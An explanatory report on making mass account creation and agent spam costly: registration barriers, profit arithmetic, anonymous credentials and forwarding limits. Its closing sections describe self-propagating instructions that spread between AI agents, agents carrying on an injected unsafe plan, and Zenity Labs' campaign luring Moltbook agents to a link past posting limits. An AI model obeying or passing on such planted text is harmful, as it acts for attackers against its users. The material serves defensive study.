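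The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. But an operator can often avoid a high price by registering with a number from another country. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, points out that few users would notice that a Facebook account posting about US elections came from Russia. If a platform treats numbers from all countries alike, an operator therefore needs to pay only for the cheapest number the platform accepts.

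WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as local needs a local number. In the 30 days before national elections, verification prices in the countries voting rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, while the researchers found no link between prices and elections for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence campaigns raised demand. The pattern fits that explanation, but prices alone can't identify the buyers. X has begun to label accounts with their country of origin, which could have a similar effect, but many of the vendors in the study sell ways around such labels.

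Governments can also raise prices. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned registration by third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of verifications registered there. They still sold verifications from other countries, so a national law mainly helps platforms where the phone number's country matters.

### Payments, documents and invitations

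A payment barrier requires a card and enough money for the fee. X's subscription for verified accounts works partly as one, although X uses it to sell higher limits rather than entry. Subscribers pay every month, so an operator can't pay once and keep the account forever. The platform also has to limit the number of accounts per card, or an operator can use one card to open as many as they can afford. An operator may use stolen cards or buy accounts that already have a good payment record. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells Google Ads accounts with elevated trust, at listed prices from £5 to €300.

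Every honest newcomer also has to pay the fee. If 100 real people join for each fake account, a $1 fee takes $100 from real people for every $1 it takes from spammers. A refundable deposit would be fairer, because people who behave well would get it back, while an operator would lose it whenever the platform removed an account. It would still exclude people who have no card or can't spare the money.

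Some platforms check identity by asking for a photograph or number from a government-issued document, sometimes with a live picture of the holder. A platform that records which documents it has accepted can then count accounts per person. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a distinct real person, could serve the same purpose without revealing who the person is. Someone who passes either check can still sell the account. DomainTools found a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that advertises some as "real-name verified", which implies they have passed China's national identity check.

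An invitation system requires existing members to vouch for each new one. Douceur identified the weakness in this approach. If a platform admits anyone three members vouch for, an operator who gets three fake accounts in can use them to vouch for any number of others. Limiting the number of invitations slows this growth without stopping it. If each new account may invite five people, one fake account can lead to 5⁶ = 15,625 new accounts in the sixth round alone. The platform could make new members wait before inviting anyone, or hold members responsible for the people they admit. It can also use its record of who invited whom to trace a group of fake accounts to the member who let the first one in. But newcomers who know nobody on the platform can't join.

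### Waiting periods and address caps

A platform can let people register freely but prevent new accounts from posting for, say, a week. The wait adds very little to an operator's costs, because software can register accounts in advance and leave them until they are old enough. After the first week, an operator who registers 100 accounts a day has another 100 ready to post each day. The delay does more if the platform can detect fake accounts while they wait. If it catches 10% of those that remain each day, only about 48% (0.9⁷) survive the week, which roughly doubles the price of a usable account. Detection is difficult when an idle account gives the platform little to examine.

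A waiting period for new accounts also makes impulsive abuse less convenient, because someone who has just lost an account can't return that evening to continue an argument. It also delays honest newcomers who joined to ask an urgent question.

A cap on registrations per network address forces anyone creating accounts in bulk to use more addresses or take longer. Moltbook had no effective cap, so a single agent could register accounts as fast as the site could process them. Even under Bluesky's generous cap of 28,800 new accounts per address a day, Nagli's 500,000 registrations from one address would have taken more than 17 days. Under a cap of 10 a day, the same number would require 50,000 addresses for one day, or 500 addresses for 100 days.

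Operators can rent the extra addresses. Some SIM farms in the Cambridge study also sell connections through mobile networks to disguise where traffic comes from. A strict cap hurts legitimate users who share an address, such as students in a dormitory. Address caps also rely on outside authorities in the hidden way Douceur describes. His example is a storage system that used internet addresses to tell participants apart, and so in effect trusted the bodies that allocate them. He noted that privacy features proposed for a newer version of the internet's addressing system would weaken that protection.

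### When mass registration pays

Mass registration is profitable while an account costs less than it earns before removal. If c is the price of an account, r its actions per day, d its expected days before removal and v the value of each action after other costs, such as running the model, the condition is

c < v × r × d

Suppose a spam post is worth a tenth of a cent and the platform allows each account 20 posts a day. Each account then earns 2 cents a day, and the most an operator can profitably pay for an account depends on how long it lasts.

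| Expected days before removal | Price at which registration stops paying |
|---|---|
| 30 | $0.60 |
| 10 | $0.20 |
| 5 | $0.10 |
| 3 | $0.06 |
| 1 | $0.02 |

If an account costs 10 cents and the platform removes it after 30 days, the operator makes a profit of 50 cents. The platform can eliminate that profit by raising the price of an account to 60 cents or by removing accounts after five days. It could also combine smaller changes, such as raising the price to 20 cents and removing accounts after ten days.

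A platform can make registration more expensive or remove fake accounts faster to the same effect, because the profit depends on the ratio of c to d. If the platform catches a constant share h of the fake accounts each day, they last 1/h days on average, and the rule becomes c × h < v × r. Doubling the price of an account therefore shifts the break-even point as much as doubling the daily chance of removal. A platform that can't raise the price without losing legitimate users can invest in detection instead, and one with poor detection can require more from people when they register.

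Judging by market prices, the margins may be much larger than in this example. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study, co-authored by Dek, which found that 200 fake comments on a typical social media post cost about ten euros, or roughly 5 cents each. At that price, an account that cost 10 cents pays for itself after two comments. An account that cost $4.93, the average in Japan, needs 99 comments, which takes five days at 20 a day. The seller's actual profit is smaller, because the seller also pays for network addresses and other services, and some accounts fail before they post.

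If a platform has no rate limit, removing accounts faster is a poor substitute for making them more expensive. The operator behind the largest Moltbook burst published 4,999 posts in a minute. If each post were worth a tenth of a cent, the burst would have been worth about $5, so an operator who paid 10 cents for the account would have profited even if the platform had removed it within a minute. A limit of 20 posts a day would have reduced the account's first-day value to 2 cents.

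The opposite strategy is to use many accounts and post very little from each. Among the malicious posts that 10a Labs classified on Moltbook, one cluster of cryptocurrency scam links contained about 112 posts from 112 accounts. It is unclear from the data whether one operator controlled them all, but a rate limit would not have affected accounts that posted only once. A rate limit could easily have restrained another cluster, which contained about 207 trading scam posts from only two accounts.

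The rule is less useful when a single action can be worth a lot. If one scam message in 10,000 earns $500, the average message is worth 5 cents, and adding a few cents to the price of an account won't deter the sender. A government that wants to influence an election may not need a profit, but the price of accounts still limits how many it can buy with a given budget.

An agent that opens accounts on its own initiative may not weigh costs against benefits, so whether a barrier stops it depends mostly on what its operator has given it. An agent with an email account can pass an email check, but it also needs access to a phone number to receive a text message, or a card to pay a fee. A barrier that costs a professional spammer 10 cents may therefore be enough to stop this kind of agent.

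## Holding one operator to one allowance

Registration barriers make each extra account harder or more expensive to get, but an operator who gets one still gains an extra allowance. A platform could remove that benefit by making everything one operator runs share a single allowance. If the limit were 50 posts a day, an operator with 1,000 accounts could then make 50 posts a day in total, the same as an operator with one account. To do this, the platform must either recognise that the accounts share an operator or require something that each operator can obtain only once.

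Agents make operators harder to recognise. Sites often tell visitors apart by network address and by small differences between their devices. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that agents hosted by one AI company share a narrow range of addresses and run on the same software and hardware, so honest and malicious users look alike. A site that blocks the source of an attack may therefore block all of that company's customers.

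### Anonymity, accountability and openness

A platform may want to let people act without being identified, penalise operators for past offences, and admit anyone who wants to join. These aims conflict because a penalty works only if the platform can connect an operator's next request to the last offence. Anonymity hides that connection, and open registration lets the operator start again under a new name.

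A platform can admit strangers, keep operators anonymous and enforce limits on each operator, but doing any two of these is much easier than doing all three. Moltbook was open and asked for almost no identification, so a suspended operator could return immediately. A site that checks passports can admit any passport holder and enforce a ban, but users have to reveal their identities to the site. A company's internal forum could give each employee ten anonymous posts a month, but strangers could not join.

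Anonymous credentials are meant to extend the internal forum's arrangement to the public. A gatekeeper checks each operator once, and the operator can then prove to a site that it passed the check, without revealing who it is. If the limit is 50 posts a day, for example, the site can refuse an operator's 51st post but generally can't find out who wrote the first 50.

### Single-use tokens

The simplest version is Privacy Pass, a family of protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An "attester" vouches for the user, an "issuer" signs tokens, and the user's software gives the site one token with each request. The site refuses any token it has already received. In Cloudflare's example, an AI company acts as attester and lets each signed-in customer obtain 100 tokens an hour. The company has a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer could otherwise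 stop trusting it.

A blind signature prevents the issuer from recognising a token later. In the version based on RSA, a common signature method, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Leaving out some formatting, the exchange works as follows:

1. The client picks a random message m and a random number r, and sends m′ = m × rᵉ mod N (the remainder after dividing by N).
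2. The issuer signs m′ by raising it to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r mod N.
3. The client divides by r. This leaves mᵈ, a valid signature on m, which the issuer has never seen.

With toy numbers N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a client with m = 5 and r = 2 sends 7. The issuer returns 28, and the client halves it to get 14. The issuer sees only 7 and 28, while the token contains 5 and 14. Any other usable message could also have produced 7 with a different r, so the issuer cannot work out which token came from which exchange, however much computing power it has.

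Cloudflare identifies three drawbacks of using tokens to limit agents. The client and issuer exchange about half a kilobyte for every token, even if the client needs thousands. A client can't safely show one token to two sites, because the sites could compare records and learn that they had the same visitor. No one can cancel a token after it is issued, so an attacker can use any remaining tokens even after a site detects the attack.

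### Anonymous rate-limited credentials

An anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC) replaces a batch of tokens with one credential that the client can show a fixed number of times. The IETF's working group abandoned ARC in July 2026, but the design shows how a site can count requests without knowing who sends them. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) sets out the mathematics. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, 2026) specifies the messages that clients and sites exchange.

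The site and the issuer have to be the same entity, or at least share a private key, because checking a credential requires the key that created it. A company that protects many websites, such as Cloudflare, could issue credentials for all of them. The process has four steps:

1. **Request.** The client generates a secret number m. It sends the issuer a commitment to m, which works like a sealed envelope: the issuer can't read the number, and the client can't change it later. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it formed the commitment correctly without revealing m.
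2. **Issue.** The issuer checks the proof and uses its private key to compute an authentication code for the sealed number. It also proves that it used its published key, since it could track a client by giving it a credential made with a special key.
3. **Showing.** The client has N numbered slots, from 0 to N − 1. To use slot i, it computes a tag, (m + i)⁻¹ × T, where T is a point on an elliptic curve derived from the site's name and other public information, such as the date. It disguises the credential with fresh random numbers and sends it with the tag. A further proof shows that the credential is genuine, that the tag was computed from its secret, and that i is in the permitted range.
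4. **Check.** The site verifies the proof and looks for the tag in its records. If the tag is already there, the site refuses the request. Otherwise it stores the tag and accepts.

If N is 3, the client can produce three different tags, from slots 0, 1 and 2. For a fourth request, it can reuse a slot, which produces a tag the site already has, or try slot 3, for which it can't produce a valid proof. The site therefore enforces the limit without knowing how many showings any client has left.

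The site can't link two showings by the same client because the disguised credential looks different each time, and anyone who doesn't know m can't see that the tags are related. The slot number also has to stay hidden, since a site that saw slot 90 would know the client was a heavy user. Yun and colleagues hide it, but the message format in Yun's companion draft still sent it openly. Privacy also depends on how many other clients use the site, because an agent that makes the only requests in a given period can't be confused with anyone else.

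Yun does not specify how ARC's issuer decides who may have a credential. This step matters most for holding one operator to one allowance, because an operator who obtains 1,000 credentials gets 1,000 allowances. The limit also applies separately to each site, so a client limited to 50 showings a day can make 10,000 a day across 200 sites that accept its credential. GitHub's cap on open pull requests likewise applies separately to each repository.

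### Credit that a site can withhold

Anonymous credit tokens (ACT) give the site more control after it issues them. Under Schlesinger and Meunier's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), the client starts with a hidden balance of credits. To make a request, it reveals its credential's one-time serial number and proves that it has enough credits for the request. The site checks that the serial number is new and returns a fresh credential containing the remaining credit, which the draft calls a refund. The site never learns the balance, so it can't use the balance to recognise the client.

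A client must wait for each refund before spending again, so an agent can't send hundreds of requests at once with one credential, which ARC would allow up to its limit. The site can also end a client's access by withholding the refund.

Cloudflare proposes combining the two schemes. A client would use an ARC credential with a limit of one to enter a site and receive a balance of ACT credits. The site would deduct few credits for ordinary requests and more for suspicious ones. With 100 credits, for example, an agent could make 100 requests at 1 credit each but only five at 20 credits each. If the site withheld a refund, the agent could not collect a new balance, because it would already have used its one entry.

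The balance is a crude record of a client's behaviour, but the site still has to judge each request without seeing the earlier ones. A reply that looks harmless may be one of 500 near-identical replies, which the site could recognise as spam only by seeing them together.

Cloudflare also measured how much work each scheme requires. These totals for 1,000 requests are the sum of its figures for issuing and using the credentials. VOPRF tokens are a faster kind of single-use token that only their issuer can check.

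| Scheme | Server computing time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens, blind RSA | 2.7 seconds | 0.8 MB |
| Single-use tokens, VOPRF | 0.16 seconds | 0.16 MB |
| ARC, 2025 version | 0.74 seconds | 0.29 MB |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2.0 MB |

The ARC figures predate the proof that a hidden slot number is in range. With that proof, each showing takes about 1.6 kilobytes for a limit of 1,000, according to the formula in Yun and colleagues' draft, compared with 288 bytes in Cloudflare's test. This removes most of ARC's data savings over ACT. Data and processing time matter to a site that checks every page request, but much less to one that checks only posts, since even ACT takes the server less than two thousandths of a second per post.

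### What anonymity prevents a site from doing

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies these ideas to automated agents. An agent's operator registers with an attester, which might check that the operator is a registered company or charge it $100. The agent then proves to each site that it holds the attester's approval, without identifying itself, and receives an ARC credential. The proof includes a code that is always the same for that approval, site and time period, so the site can refuse to give the same agent a second credential in that period.

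A site can use this system to limit each agent's requests, to admit only agents that meet an attester's conditions, and to set different limits for different attesters. It can't allow or deny particular agents, or audit an agent's behavior over time. If an approved agent posts abuse, the site can reject the post or stop accepting every agent that attester approved, but it can't tell the attester which customer was responsible.

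Rescorla and Barnes accept these restrictions so that sites can't easily discriminate against individual agents. This is reasonable for agents that read web pages, where the main harm is excessive traffic. It suits social networks less well, because moderators often need an account's history to recognise harassment or fraud.

Operators can also evade the limits by cooperating. If one operator uses only site A and another uses only site B, each can lend the other its unused allowance, so each gets twice the intended limit on the site it uses. Cheap registration is a larger weakness because it lets one operator register repeatedly. At $100 per registration, 1,000 allowances would cost $100,000, compared with $100 for 1,000 accounts at 10 cents each. The draft is an early proposal and has not yet had significant security analysis.

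### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes counting people through credentials from an issuer, such as a government. The issuer would check that each applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The holder could then prove this to websites without giving a name. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so two websites could not match their records, even with the issuer's help.

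A person's pseudonym stays the same on any one website, so the platform can add up the activity of all the accounts under that pseudonym and apply one limit. If the platform bans a pseudonym, the person can't get a replacement from the same issuer, which makes the ban much harder to escape than with ARC. The drawback is that the platform can link everything the person does there.

World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, is a prominent attempt to build such a system. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system converts the images into a code and compares it with the codes of people already registered, to stop anyone from enrolling twice.

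Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use these credentials to show that an AI agent acts for a real person. For example, the holder could sign a statement that permits an agent with a particular key to act under their pseudonym until a certain date. If someone authorised five agents, the platform would count all five against the same allowance. A company can be an operator but is not a person, so its employees would have to lend their own credentials, or platforms would need separate rules for organisations.

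People may also rent out their credentials. Suppose a spammer pays $10 a month to rent one, and the platform allows each account 20 posts a day. Each post costs about 1.7 cents, roughly 100 times as much as with a 10-cent account that lasts a month. Defenders of personhood credentials can therefore accept some renting, since each additional allowance still requires another willing person. This argument is weaker where many people would accept a small payment, or where the buyer is a government with a large budget.

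A thief can use a stolen credential in the same way, and the victim may be unable to get another. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire and requiring holders to verify themselves again periodically, which limits how long a stolen or rented credential works. More frequent checks protect better but burden holders more, especially those who lack documents or a suitable device.

An issuer could also refuse someone unfairly, go out of business or issue fake credentials to its allies. Proponents suggest having several issuers, so that nobody depends on one. This weakens the limit somewhat, because a person with credentials from five accepted issuers could have five allowances. A platform that would otherwise face thousands of accounts can still manage five, as long as no issuer is corrupt.

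### Signed requests and attested accounts

The alternative is for agents to identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, an agent's operator publishes a public key linked to the operator's domain and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. A site can check the signature to identify the responsible domain, then limit or block that domain whatever network address the requests come from.

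The domain often belongs to the AI company that hosts the agent, not to the customer who instructs it. Cloudflare supports using Web Bot Auth to identify the company but opposes extending it to individual users because of the privacy risk. A site that limits requests by signature may therefore put thousands of customers under one allowance, and the site depends on the AI company to find any customer who misbehaves. Someone who runs their own agents can get more allowances by registering more domains, unless sites restrict domains they don't recognise.

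A protocol that Cloudflare designed with the payments company Stripe links an agent's account to a particular user. Since April 2026, agents have been able to open Cloudflare accounts, buy domains and publish websites for their users (Cloudflare, 2026, *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy*). The user signs in to Stripe and must accept Cloudflare's terms. When the agent chooses a service, Stripe attests to the user's identity. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one and returns an access key for the agent. Otherwise, the user is asked to grant access to the existing account.

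Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider, so an agent using ten providers could spend $1,000 a month. The user can raise the limit.

This cap protects the user from a large bill, but it does little to limit what an agent does elsewhere. For example, an agent may be able to buy several domains for $100, and it could use email addresses at those domains to register accounts on other platforms. Stripe's attestation also doesn't necessarily show that each user is a distinct person. Cloudflare matches users by email address and doesn't describe any check for one person with several Stripe logins. Cloudflare also lets any platform with signed-in users take Stripe's role, so the value of an attestation will depend on how carefully that platform checks its users.

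### Information, revocation and leaks

| Method | What the site learns | Who can cut off access | If someone copies the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | An approved client has an unused slot | Nobody, until the credential expires | Owner and thief share the remaining showings |
| ACT | A client has enough credit | The site, by withholding a refund | Whoever spends first gets the remaining credit |
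| Personhood credential | A pseudonym that is constant on that site | The site; the issuer, when the credential expires | The thief can act under the victim's pseudonym |
| Web Bot Auth | The domain responsible for the agent | The site, or the domain's owner by changing its key | The thief can sign as that domain until the key changes |
| Stripe and Cloudflare | The identity Stripe attests to, and a means of payment | Cloudflare, by closing the account | The thief can use the account until someone cancels the key |

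Anonymous credentials limit the damage from a leak. A stolen ARC credential with a limit of 50 allows at most 50 uses per site in each period, however many copies the thief distributes. The owner may notice the theft only when the site refuses a slot that the thief has already used. ACT is stricter. Schlesinger and Meunier explain that if two people hold copies of one credential, the site accepts the first spend and rejects the second because its serial number has already been used.

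The same anonymity makes recovery difficult, because the issuer can't tell which showings belong to the victim. In principle, someone whose ARC credential was stolen could reveal its secret number, m. The site could then calculate all the credential's tags and refuse them, but it could also use its stored tags to identify the victim's past requests.

If a key is stolen from a named account, the owner can report the theft and the platform can cancel that key without cancelling anyone else's. Until the key is cancelled, the thief may be able to do much more than use up the owner's allowance. For example, a stolen Cloudflare key could let someone alter the victim's website, which a spending cap would not prevent.

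Whether a platform should require operators to identify themselves depends on what it wants to limit. A platform that only needs to cap each visitor at 1,000 searches a day has little reason to know who they are. It has a stronger case for requiring a named operator if agents can publish software that other people install, since it may need to investigate a single upload months later.

### Deployment and the quantum problem

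Single-use Privacy Pass tokens are already widely used, unlike the multi-use schemes. In July 2026, the IETF's working group stopped developing ARC because it could not find an attractive version that would keep showings unlinkable once powerful quantum computers exist. Benjamin Schwartz recorded the decision in the history of the protocol draft (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). That draft expired on 3 September, as did Yun and colleagues' draft on the mathematics.

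Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work backwards from an ARC tag to the value m + i. An attacker could do this for every tag in a site's old records and look for values less than N apart. If N is 100 and two tags give values that differ by 14, they almost certainly came from the same credential, because the secrets are enormous random numbers that would hardly ever fall so close together by chance. A site could therefore store tags now and link them years later. Patton mentions 2029 as a possible early date for such quantum computers.

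ACT doesn't have this weakness in its current form. The issuer sees only a commitment to the next serial number, and every possible serial number is equally consistent with it, so a quantum computer could not link a client's requests. A quantum computer could still defeat the limit by forging credentials. Patton thinks the first quantum attacks are unlikely to target them, because impersonating a site such as google.com would be much more valuable. He also describes a repair for ARC that calculates tags from a random polynomial. This would hide the links permanently, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of showings, so it suits only low limits.

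ACT is still experimental. Schlesinger and Meunier's February 2026 draft was an individual proposal that the IETF had not endorsed. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT for limiting AI agents, and Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* lets developers try requesting and spending credits. Rescorla and Barnes built their April proposal on ARC but note that other methods could replace it.

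The identified route is further along in practice. The Stripe and Cloudflare protocol launched as an open beta that ordinary customers could use. However, it covers hosting and related services, not posting on social networks.

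## Limits on spread and replication

A limit on each operator restricts what that operator's accounts do, but not what others do with the output. People may forward a message, agents may act on a post and repeat it, and an agent may start other agents. Platforms and developers can restrain this growth by limiting how many people or agents each copy of a message or agent can reach.

### The reproduction number

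The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies, forwards or infections that each existing one causes. In its simplest form:

R = contacts per copy × chance that each contact passes it on

Suppose everyone who passes on a rumour sends it to 20 people, and each recipient has a 10% chance of passing it on. Each sender then leads to an average of R = 20 × 0.1 = 2 new senders, so the number of new senders doubles each round and reaches 1,024 after ten rounds. If the app limits each person to five recipients, R falls to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the rumour dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 senders, including the person who started it.

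The same cap only delays a more contagious rumour. If each recipient has a 30% chance of passing it on, the cap lowers R from 6 to 1.5, which is still above 1. The number of new senders per round would pass a million in round 35 instead of round 8, assuming enough people still hadn't heard the rumour.

The formula can also overstate a cap's effect. A limit of five doesn't affect people who would have sent the rumour to three friends, and people who have to choose five recipients will probably choose the most interested ones. If that raises the chance that a recipient forwards it from 10% to 20%, R is 1 rather than 0.5. An operator can also start many chains at once. With R at 0.5, 10,000 accounts that each post the rumour once lead to about 20,000 senders in total, so a cap on forwarding works best alongside barriers to opening accounts.

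### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp has tried such caps on a huge scale. The company can't read the app's encrypted messages, so it has few ways to slow a rumour other than limiting how messages travel. False rumours on the app about child kidnappers led to more than two dozen deaths in India, according to *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025).

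| Date | Most chats per forward | Effect the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 (test) | 20, or 5 in India | "Significantly reduced" forwarding |
| January 2019 | 5 everywhere | 25% fewer forwards worldwide |
| April 2020 | 1, for messages with a long forwarding history | 70% fewer highly forwarded messages |

WhatsApp described the test and its outcome in *More changes to forwarding* (2018), which it updated when it extended the limit of five to everyone. The limit of 20 comes from Meyer's *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages* (2019), and the 25% figure comes from a company post reproduced in iClarified's *WhatsApp Imposes New Limits on Message Forwarding to Stop Spread of Misinformation* (2020).

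WhatsApp announced the 70% fall about three weeks after it introduced the one-chat limit (The Star, *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%*, 2020). The company gave no comparison group, and forwarding might have fallen anyway as the first weeks of the pandemic passed. NDTV noted that fewer forwards do not necessarily mean less misinformation.

The figure also excludes copies that have lost their forwarding history. Fact-checkers in Brazil told Poynter (2018) that people saved images and videos to their phones and sent them again as originals, which removed the "forwarded" label. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that 59% of the duplicates of content WhatsApp had flagged as "forwarded many times" lacked the flag. The one-chat limit doesn't apply to copies without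 the flag, so the true fall in circulation was probably smaller than 70%.

The limit also relies on people finding it tedious to forward a message repeatedly. MacRumors (2020) pointed out that people could still forward a message widely by repeating the steps by hand for each chat. An agent can do this all day, so to restrain one, an app would have to count the total number of times an account forwards the same message, as well as how many chats it selects at once.

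### Stopping a message or delaying it

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated limits on message forwarding using real networks of 414 public political groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. In the simulation, a user who shares a message sends it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, and every member of those groups sees it and may share it. Low limits slowed the spread about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256, but a highly contagious message still reached the whole network.

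Users in the basic simulation never lose interest in a message, so it eventually reaches everyone connected to them, however few groups each person is allowed to choose. The researchers therefore also gave messages a limited life. Under the five-group limit, a message that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly all users, one that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half, and shorter-lived messages reached fewer.

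A delay can therefore prevent much of the spread if the message goes stale in the meantime. In the data, 80% of images circulated for no more than two days. In simulations that used the real gaps between posts, a message reached 60% of Indian users within 200 minutes, well within those two days, but took more than two weeks to reach 80% of users in Indonesia.

Large groups help explain why messages still spread so much under a low forwarding limit. The median group in Liu and colleagues' data had 104 members. If 3% of them each forward a message to one other group, the message reaches about three new groups. R, counted in groups, is then about 3, even though each person obeys a one-chat limit. A smaller maximum group size would also reduce R.

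Liu and colleagues estimated how messages spread while both of WhatsApp's current limits were in force. They collected data from 5,953 groups in northern India between October 2023 and June 2024, and reconstructed the chains from when each message appeared. On average, misinformation branched to 3.68 further groups at each step and travelled 4.86 steps. Other messages that people had forwarded many times branched to 3.47 groups and travelled 4.77 steps. In the study's tree model, these averages correspond to roughly 770 groups per misinformation message and 530 per other message. The researchers saw only about 2% of groups and had no data from before the limits, so they can't say how much further the messages would have gone without them. The branching figures are also higher than R because they cover only groups that passed a message on.

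### Text that makes agents pass it on

A post can instruct any agent that reads it to repeat the instruction to others. The reproduction number applies here too, with agents in place of people. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested such text on agents that met in pairs. Each agent had its own isolated computer, exchanged a few messages with its partner and then forgot the conversation except for what it had saved in files. The researchers planted instructions in one agent and followed them through chains of up to ten meetings.

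If a share p of the agents that meet an infected agent become infected, the text spreads when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. This share depended heavily on where the infected agent saved the text. Agents that saved it in the file their software loads at every start infected 55% of their partners, so two meetings each were enough for the text to spread. Agents that saved it elsewhere infected only 17%, mostly because they did not bring it up at the next meeting, and would have needed six meetings each. A developer could therefore reduce spread by preventing agents from rewriting their start-up file.

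Infection also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all spread, even when the researchers tried to evolve text that would overcome the warning. Some warned agents even persuaded their infected partners to delete the text.

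The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, where the text had to spread through public posts, and their usual method failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and the text became less effective as agents reworded it. Only a version that also used a conventional malicious program spread moderately well. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at self-propagating text, but none was very successful.

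*AgentWorm* (2026) gives a far more alarming reproduction number of 21 to 32. This comes from a model of an agent network, not from an observed outbreak. Each agent contacts five others per cycle, and people clean up only 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infected agent keeps spreading the attack for 20 cycles on average. The model's formula is

R = ln(1 + k × s) / −ln(1 − g)

where k is the number of contacts per cycle, s the chance that a contact becomes infected, and g the share of infected agents that people clean up per cycle. The published range implies values of s from about 39% to 83%. Keeping those values and changing the other two gives:

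| Contacts per cycle | Cleaned up per cycle | R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 21–32 |
| 1 | 5% | 6–12 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.6–2.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5–0.9 |

In this model, a strict contact limit and rapid clean-up together stop the attack, but neither does so alone. A platform that limits how many strangers an agent can message therefore still needs ways to find infected agents and reach their operators.

An agent that almost never comes up with a harmful plan in normal use may still readily continue one that is already in progress. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks. The agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal runs, but when the researchers inserted the record of an unsafe plan already in progress, the agents carried it out in 40–95% of runs. The experiment presented the plan as earlier work in the same session, which probably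 persuades an agent more than a stranger's message would.

### Zenity's campaign on Moltbook

A campaign on Moltbook in 2026 tested how well posting limits protect agents from manipulation. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security company Zenity Labs, describes how its researchers wrote posts that encouraged agents to follow a link to a website the researchers controlled. The site only recorded each visitor's network address. Moltbook's default instructions tell agents to fetch new posts every 30 minutes, so the researchers only had to get a post in front of agents while it was still new.

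Moltbook allowed a new account one post every two hours, and one every 30 minutes after its first day. Spam pushed each post out of the list of new posts within about five to ten minutes, so an account more than a day old could keep a post on the list for only a sixth to a third of the time. Moltbook also suspended accounts that repeated a post, for 24 hours the first time and for a week each time after that.

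The researchers overcame the posting limit by opening more accounts and waiting for them to mature. With each account limited to one post per half hour, three to six accounts taking turns can keep a post visible continuously. The researchers varied the personas, structures and tones of their generated posts to pass the duplicate check, and upvoted the posts from their own accounts. They copied Moltbook's list of new posts to their own server, where no posting limit applied, and tried variations on their own agents to find out which wording worked.

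In less than a week, the site recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity Labs counts each address as an agent, although some agents may have shared an address or used several. The campaign shows that a few accounts can reach many agents directly. Other agents also republished variations of the posts, but Zenity didn't measure how many visits these copies produced, so it's unclear whether the posts would have kept spreading without the original accounts.

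The posting limit and duplicate check hindered the researchers, who had to wait for accounts to age and rewrite their best posts. But Moltbook checked for duplicates by comparing wording, which a language model can change at almost no cost. All the posts led to the researchers' website, so a limit on how often new accounts may link to the same unfamiliar site would have applied to them as a single campaign. An attacker could get around that limit by buying more domains, but these cost more than rewording posts.

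### Throttling contact with strangers

Defenders tried to slow the spread of computer worms long before AI agents existed. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the Code Red worm reached hundreds of thousands of machines in less than a day, and Slammer infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes. People couldn't respond that quickly, so the defence had to be automatic.

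In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories proposed a "virus throttle". It relies on the fact that a healthy computer mostly contacts the same few machines, while a worm tries as many new ones as it can. The throttle works in three steps:

1. The computer keeps a short list of machines it has contacted recently, for example five. Connections to these go through at once.
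2. A connection to any other machine joins a queue. The throttle releases one connection a second and puts the new machine on the list in place of the oldest.
3. If the queue grows very long, the throttle treats this as a sign of infection and can block further connections.

Suppose a computer can connect to only one new machine per second, and any further attempts wait in a queue. An ordinary user rarely notices the delay. A worm that tries 200 new machines a second spreads 200 times more slowly, and its queue grows by 199 connections every second, which soon reveals the worm.

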